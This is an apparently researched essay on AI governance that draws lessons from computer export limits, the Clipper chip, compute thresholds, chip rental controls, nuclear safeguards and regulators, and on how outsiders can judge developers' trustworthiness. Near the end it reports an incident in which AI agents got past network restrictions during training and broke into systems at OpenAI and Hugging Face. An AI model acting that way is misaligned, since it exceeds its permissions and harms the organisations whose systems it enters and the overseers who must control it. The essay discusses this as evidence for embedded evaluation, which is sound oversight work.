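APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The government set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops.

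The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives examples of how the rating is calculated. A processor that performs 0.0052 trillion operations per second is rated at 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156, so a server with four of them is rated at 0.00624. If a buyer connects a thousand of these servers with ordinary network cables, the rating is still 0.00624, because the formula counts only the fastest server. But 4,096 similar processors inside a Cray supercomputer, connected by the manufacturer's own high-speed network, are rated at 6.39, more than eight times the limit.

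Officials stopped trying to control clusters of ordinary machines and limited the controls to what the rule calls a "controllable class" of computers. This made the rule easier to enforce, but a determined buyer could still assemble an unlicensed cluster.

The new limit also went out of date. By 2023 it had been raised to 29, and commercial database servers with 32 processors were close to exceeding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70. The 42 countries that coordinate these controls expected that to leave room for "a few years' growth".

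### Encryption and the Clipper chip

The United States also restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper might have to try. In the early 1990s American companies could not easily export mass-market software with keys longer than about 40 bits, though they could sell 128-bit versions at home. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

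The Clinton administration wanted Americans to have strong encryption that the police could still get past. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies, and investigators with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves.

Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside government wanted it. The agency kept the encryption method secret, so independent experts could not properly check it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt. Criminals could use alternatives such as PGP, a free encryption program that had already spread abroad over the Internet. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part meant to give investigators access. Each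 call carried a field that identified the chip's key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A user could try up to 65,536 values until a fake field passed the check, and then use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government a way to decrypt the call.

The administration tried other ways to keep access to keys, and in 1996 it let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build such access into later products. In 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, spent less than $250,000 building a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review.

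Encryption is a program, so Doctorow's argument about computers that run every program but one applies to it. The attempt to control encryption also did some lasting damage. Many websites and browsers kept supporting the weak export versions for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make them use those versions.

Giving up control of encryption turned out fairly well, because encryption protects bank accounts and medical records as well as criminals' messages. Giving up control of an AI model that helps people make biological weapons might turn out much worse, since letting everyone have that ability would bring no comparable benefit. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a guide to governing AI that is accessible but may pose great risks, and suggests that the governance of genetic engineering might be a better guide. Scientists in that field paused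 some experiments in 1974 until they could agree on precautions, and public funding agencies then made safety rules a condition of their grants.

### How compute thresholds for AI age

Compute thresholds for AI resemble the old export limits on computers, but they measure the total computing used to train a model instead of a machine's speed. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. A developer whose model crosses a threshold takes on duties such as managing risks and reporting serious incidents, but does not need a licence. A badly placed threshold therefore does less harm than a badly placed export limit did to a company that wanted to sell computers abroad.

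These thresholds go out of date as training runs grow. They also go out of date as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation, because a model can then be as capable as those the law was written for and still fall below the threshold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast this happens. Using results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If a model needs C₀ operations today, an equally good one trained *t* months later would need

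C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁶ because models trained with that much computing have started to find serious flaws in hospital software. If the computing needed halves every eight months, it falls to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after 24 months. A developer could then train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing, and the law would not apply to it. After 32 months, the computing needed is 6.25 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold too. If the true halving time is fourteen months, the computing needed after two years is about a third of the original amount, and if it is five months, about one twenty-eighth.

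The estimate concerns how well models predict text, so a particular dangerous ability might become cheaper faster or more slowly than this.

A legislature would have to lower its threshold to keep covering models with that ability, but raise it to cover only the few largest models, because the largest training runs keep growing. Lawmakers need to decide which of these goals a threshold is meant to serve. Export officials faced much the same choice with supercomputers, and mostly raised their thresholds as the computers on the market became faster.

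It also matters who can change the threshold. The 1997 law on computer exports defined its threshold in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the law required it. The European Commission can adjust its AI threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Under California's law, a state department must recommend updates every year. These arrangements should age better than the 1997 law if they are used.

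Falling costs also complicate Vermeer's suggestion that international governance like that of nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. The most expensive models may fit that description today. If the same abilities need an eighth of the computing in two years, they could move into the accessible but risky group, and monitoring large data centres would no longer find everyone who has them.

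### Chips, and renting them from abroad

Advanced chips have been the easiest part of computing to control, because only a few companies design and manufacture the best ones and the chips have to be physically shipped. Since 2023 the United States has required licences to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. Guidance from May 2026, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), confirms that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

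US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented it as a way to keep the world's AI running "on American rails". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, officials objected that the rule burdened industry and offended countries placed in a second tier. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports, the government dropped its presumption against licensing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider each application under strict conditions.

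One of those conditions addressed a gap in the controls. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in another country over the Internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule required buyers to screen their remote customers, and applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries. The renting suggests that the controls on shipments were having some effect, since a company that could easily buy the chips would have less reason to rent them abroad. It also meant that the controls had restricted where the chips were more than who could use them.

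In November 2026 the US government extended the controls to rented computing power. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that suppliers must now obtain a licence if a data centre in any country provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. This is roughly equal to 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms.

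The new rule adds up computing power across many chips, which the 2006 formula did not do for ordinary clusters. Renting is also easier for a regulator to stop, because a data centre can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can easily take back a chip that has reached China. But a rental involves no shipment for customs officers to inspect. The data centre has to find out who its customer is and who owns that customer, and it has a financial incentive not to look too closely. A buyer might also rent a smaller amount from each of several data centres, much as laboratories in the 1990s combined computers that were each below the limit.

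## What does the governance of nuclear energy show?

Millions of people wanted the computers that governments tried to control. Nuclear energy was an easier target because every nuclear weapon and almost every power reactor depends on uranium. A reactor splits atoms slowly to make heat, while a bomb splits them nearly all at once. The bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which contains far more than the natural share of uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily.

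### A plan to own the dangerous parts

In early 1946, five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, studied how the world might control atomic energy. People usually call their plan the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee they answered to, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it would fail.

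The consultants' main reason was rivalry between countries. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons require most of the same steps, so a country could legally mine uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions until the last stage. Each government would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too. Inspection would also be hard to staff. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question employees of every rank as well as check the instruments. Talented scientists were unlikely to want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own might not recognise a factory that worked on a principle unfamiliar to them.

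The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries and companies could still do work that offered no easy route to a bomb, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine. Countries would no longer compete in the dangerous work, and violations would be much easier to spot. Any national uranium mine would be illegal, a "red light", so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what the uranium was for. The Authority would also design and operate reactors, so it could attract capable people and keep up with the technology.

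The consultants expected about half of a large nuclear power industry to stay in national or private hands, using "denatured" fuel that would be very hard to turn into bombs. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that nobody can denature fuel in the way the plan required.

### Why nobody adopted it

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch changed it. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto. He left mining and refining to private industry. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only later.

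The Soviet Union proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Each side proposed that the other go first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could learn about Soviet uranium and then abandon the agreement. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before it decided whether to go on playing. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

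Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed much that the Soviet Union considered vital to its defence. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. That monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

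### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The system that eventually emerged was close to the one the consultants had rejected. Countries own their nuclear industries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave most countries a reason to accept inspection. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised to help them develop it. The five members that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They kept their weapons and did not have to accept the same inspections, and other members have complained about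 this ever since. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

### How safeguards work

A country begins by declaring what nuclear material it has and where, and by giving the agency the designs of its nuclear facilities. Each facility then keeps accounts much as a bank does. It records every delivery and shipment, and from time to time it stops to count and measure everything it holds. The calculation is

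MUF = (B + I) − (O + E)

where B is the amount at the beginning of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out and E is what the facility finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 190 kg left. If it finds 189 kg, then 1 kg is unaccounted for, and somebody has to explain whether it is stuck in the pipes, was never there because of a measuring error, or has gone.

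Inspectors check that the accounts are true. They count fuel rods, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency aims to notice the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, before a country could make a weapon from it. It sets this quantity at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that is nearly ready to use in a weapon, it aims to notice a loss within about a month.

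Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the agency has to rely more on cameras, seals and inspectors who are always on site.

If the agency's governing board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency itself cannot punish anyone, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a response. These are the same five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

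### What the inspectors caught and missed

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times. Inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the violation more than ten years before the test, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

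Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked the uranium that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the war, they learned that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The safeguards had been designed mainly to check whether declared material was still where it should be, so they missed the programme, which Iraq had not declared.

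In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country reports on more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors also began to wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. These methods helped in Iran, but only after an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. The agency learned about Libya's secret programme when Libya gave it up in 2003.

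The known failures have therefore mostly involved sites that governments never declared. Even so, the consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspection. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because countries such as Germany and Japan also had American protection and so needed a bomb less. Inspectors had been reporting on Iran's enrichment sites for years, but Israel and the United States still bombed them when diplomacy broke down in 2025.

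### An agency that promoted and regulated

In the United States, one agency was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. In the official history *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, Walker (2000) recounts that Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology in 1954 and told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue making weapons, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from the hazards. Members of Congress also pressed the commission to move faster because they feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union.

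The conflict between these jobs soon became obvious. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there safely. While his staff were still reviewing the application, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to give the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, though little radiation escaped.

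In Walker's account, the commissioners cared about safety and knew that a serious accident could destroy the industry. But they found it easier to assume that scientists would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors, so promoting nuclear power always seemed more urgent.

Something similar happened in 1970 and 1971, when researchers tested an emergency cooling system on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had let the original water escape. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. Still, the commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It had earlier moved money from this kind of safety research to developing a new reactor.

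By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the job of regulating it from the job of developing it. In its report on the bill to do so, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished". Regulation received $54 million of the commission's $386 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors, and employed 1,400 of the commission's 7,439 staff. The split took place in January 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation and a new energy research agency took over development (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

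In the 1950s, congressional staff had advised against separating regulation from promotion because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Barnard and colleagues had said much the same about international inspectors. The Senate committee tried to address this by giving the new regulator its own safety researchers, so that it would not depend on the promoter's. This seems sensible, because a regulator can do research without having to get reactors built.

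Separation reduced the conflict but did not end it. In autumn 2001, inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio because they were worried about corrosion. *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances. Workers later found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. A president can also put pressure on the regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

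### Operators that policed one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

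Later that year the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to spread such lessons and inspect one another's plants. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies. They give each plant a grade, which the institute keeps confidential, and discuss the faults with the company's chief executive. Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* treats the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and over 90% in the three years before the article. These figures measure output, not safety, and the institute was not the only cause of the increase, but badly run plants tend to shut down often. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979.

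Companies usually have good reasons not to police their rivals strictly. These companies were strict with each other partly because they shared a reputation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the companies supported the institute because the actions of any one of them affected all the others. A second meltdown anywhere in the country might have closed every plant. They also lost little by sharing what they knew, because in 1979 most of them sold electricity in separate territories and so did not compete for customers.

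Insurance gave them another reason. In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, so Congress added $500 million of public money. In 1975 it began to shift that burden to the industry by making every reactor's owner liable for part of the damage from a serious accident at any other. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the government regulator, argues that this liability led the companies to create the institute. That probably overstates the role of insurance, because in 1979 each owner's share was only $5 million per reactor, much less than the cost of a long shutdown. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988. Insurance also makes membership hard to refuse. Devanney says a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get cover, and Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds plants to account.

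A government regulator could also close the companies' plants. For years INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the company's directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure might not have been enough without the shutdown. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, its co-chairman told Claims Journal that such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

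Confidential grades make it easier for a plant to admit mistakes to its peers, but people who live near the plant cannot use them to decide whether to trust it. The institute may also have less influence over newcomers, because a company that has no reactor yet has less to lose from another company's accident than one that owns many. SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining.

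### Did regulation make nuclear power too expensive?

Many supporters of nuclear power think regulators were too strict, and that the public breathed dirtier air as a result. Coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If rules made reactors so expensive that companies burned coal instead, those rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

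Some cases support the charge. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was supposed to cost less than $100 million and ended up costing about $6 billion. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better plans for evacuating the area around a plant. The local county decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part, and the finished plant never sold power commercially. At other plants, the rules changed during construction, so the owners had to rebuild parts they had already installed while interest accumulated on their loans.

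The rules did not always match the size of the risk, either. In 1969 two scientists claimed that the radiation nuclear plants were allowed to release could cause thousands of cancers a year. Walker reports that most experts thought the danger was far smaller, but in 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed cutting the limits about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. The change may not have cost much, since most plants already released less than 1% of the existing limit into the air and less than 3% into water.

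Nuclear power was also expensive for reasons other than regulation. In 1962, before most of the stricter rules, the fourteen American reactors in operation or under construction were far from competitive with coal. In the 1970s interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected. Some companies also began building before they had finished the design. Two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Poor planning and construction faults caused much of the overrun. Weak regulation can be expensive as well. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

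Both sides are partly right, and they disagree mostly about how much of the cost to blame on regulators. The regulators' clearest mistake was to keep changing the requirements for plants already half built. Companies can follow a strict rule much more cheaply if they know about it before they start building.

### Is AI enough like nuclear energy?

Many people have used this history to think about AI, including those who want an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do this. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and make recommendations.

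Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address. The first group covers the early years of a powerful technology, when scientists and politicians were still working out how to respond. The second covers rivalry between countries, and includes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". To deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI, countries would threaten to attack the computers needed for it. The third group covers international institutions and agreements, and the fourth, which is newer, covers safety rules within a country.

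Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ a lot. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI rivalry is different. It can also help people avoid approaches that failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead, and they argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. Finally, ambitious ideas for AI are easier to discuss because governments once seriously discussed an equally ambitious idea, giving up control of atomic energy.

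This claim is persuasive but fairly modest. Hatz included only works whose writers had already decided that nuclear history was relevant to AI, so it is not surprising that they found uses for it. An analogy can also suggest many ideas without showing that any of them would work.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and matters to governments mostly because of weapons. It adds that AI has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few countries can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China, other countries can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Finally, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how others treat that country,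 whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually.

The point about ingredients is the most important, and the consultants of 1946 would probably have agreed. They thought control was feasible because bombs required uranium, and wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced chips are somewhere between uranium and clay. They are scarcer than clay, but a trained model can run on many kinds of chip.

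But the article sets too high a standard when it objects that controls on chips would only buy time. Nuclear controls did not fully stop the spread of technology either. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took enrichment designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls were still useful because they made bombs slower and more expensive to build. The article is also less opposed to strict control than its title suggests. It recommends learning from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

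Some nuclear practices suit AI much better than others, depending on what made them work.

| Nuclear practice | What made it work | Would it work for advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a key ingredient | Bombs need rare material | Partly, while few companies can make the best chips |
| Accounting for material | A theft leaves less behind | For chips, but not for a model's parameters, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original |
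| Banning an activity outright, whatever its purpose | Few people have an innocent reason for it | Perhaps for the very largest training runs, but not for ordinary computing |
| Separating the regulator from the promoter | Money and expert staff of its own | Yes, if it can recruit people who understand the models |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | Operators learn from one another's faults | Yes, though developers may fear giving away secrets |
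| Peer inspection | Shared losses, insurance, little competition and a regulator that can close plants | Only partly, because frontier developers compete directly |

The practices near the top of the table depend most on the physics of uranium, while those near the bottom depend more on law, money and incentives, which a government can change. Hatz likewise found that the works on domestic safety rules were quite optimistic about adapting nuclear methods to AI. One such method requires the developer to show that a risk is below a set limit before going ahead, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the risk is too high. Nuclear engineers can often estimate how likely a pipe or a pump is to fail, but AI developers have much less evidence for estimating how likely a new model is to do something dangerous.

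## How can outsiders tell whether a developer is trustworthy?

People who depend on an AI developer cannot read its internal test results, so they have to judge it by what it publishes, how it has behaved and what outside examiners report. This is difficult because trustworthy and untrustworthy developers both gain from looking safe. A good reputation, earned or not, helps a company attract customers and skilled staff and avoid strict regulation.

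### Cheap and costly signals

Employers face a similar problem because they cannot know in advance how productive an applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree could help them identify more productive applicants, even if it taught nothing useful, as long as those applicants found it easier to earn. An expensive signal that costs everyone the same, such as a grand headquarters, mostly shows that a company has money.

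Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to calculate how much a signal should change someone's mind. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be good or bad, where a good developer is one that would keep its safety promises even at great expense. Writing a safety policy is cheap, so 90% of good developers publish one and so do 80% of bad ones. After seeing a policy, the outsider should believe

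P(good | policy) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%

Now suppose the developer lets outsiders search its records and publish what they find. This costs more if the developer has something to hide, so perhaps 60% of good developers would do it but only 10% of bad ones:

P(good | open records) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 86%

The strength of a signal depends on how much more likely good developers are to send it than bad ones. Here, good developers are six times as likely as bad ones to open their records, but only 1.125 times as likely to publish a policy. It would take about fifteen independent signals as weak as the policy to match open records, and such signals usually aren't independent, because one communications department can produce them all. A missing policy would be more informative than a published one, since the outsider's confidence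 that the developer is good would fall to 33%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They would also change over time. If customers began to insist on open records and half of the bad developers gave in, opening records would raise an outsider's belief that a developer is trustworthy to only about 55%. A bad developer might also offer something less revealing under the same name, such as records its lawyers had already screened.

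### Why a good record may not be enough

Good conduct is harder to fake than a policy, but a developer that would break its promises for a large gain has good reason to keep them while the gain is small. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a bad record than from a good one. Suppose good developers report a minor fault 95% of the time and bad ones report it 90% of the time. If an outsider initially saw a 50% chance that a developer was good, ten reported faults in a row would raise that to only about 63%. Discovering a single concealed fault would instead lower it from 50% to 33%.

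A developer can also have a clean record because its models were too weak to do much harm, and such a record doesn't show that it can handle more capable models safely. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act against people's intentions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

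Success can also weaken a developer's self-interested reason to be honest, on which Hardin's account of trust depends, because customers may stay with a dishonest developer if nobody else can match its model.

Those who want power most try hardest to get it, so the people who end up with it are not a random sample. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang asked university students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Students who reported implausibly high totals were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues ran a similar study in Denmark, *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), and found the opposite. Corruption is much rarer in Denmark, so one plausible explanation is that a job attracts dishonest people when they expect to profit from it. If so, control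 of a very powerful model could attract them, because it could be extremely profitable.

Selection can also favour optimists. Suppose ten equally honest developers each estimate how dangerous a new model would be, and any of them can build it. The developer with the lowest estimate will probably be the one to build it, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low.

### Scorecards

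Several groups have tried to score developers systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered the 16 companies that made safety commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers built a detailed marking scheme from the eight commitments and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

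A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company's security was bad. A company might reasonably keep some of its defences secret. It might also claim to have excellent defences that it doesn't have.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators, and a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people.

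The panel can consider how good a safety measure is as well as whether it exists, but the grades depend on its members' judgement and partly on what companies say about themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, OpenAI stated that outside testers had received both early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. The testers would be better placed to say whether this access was adequate.

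Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, partly because the indicators became stricter and newly added companies disclosed little. IBM scored 95, far ahead of developers with much more powerful models. Openness makes a developer easier to judge, but a company could score well by disclosing that it had hardly tested a dangerous model.

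All these scores date from 2025. They also give companies a reason to publish whatever raises their score, and a policy written for that purpose is a weaker signal of trustworthiness.

Some of the most important evidence never becomes public. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, got past network restrictions during internal training and testing and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier. An examiner would have had to be inside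 the company during training.

### Who pays the checker?

Putting an examiner inside a company does not guarantee honest reports. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Over two years they studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for the new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants soon after the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old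 rules.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the main problem with the old system was its incentives rather than the dishonesty of the people it attracted.

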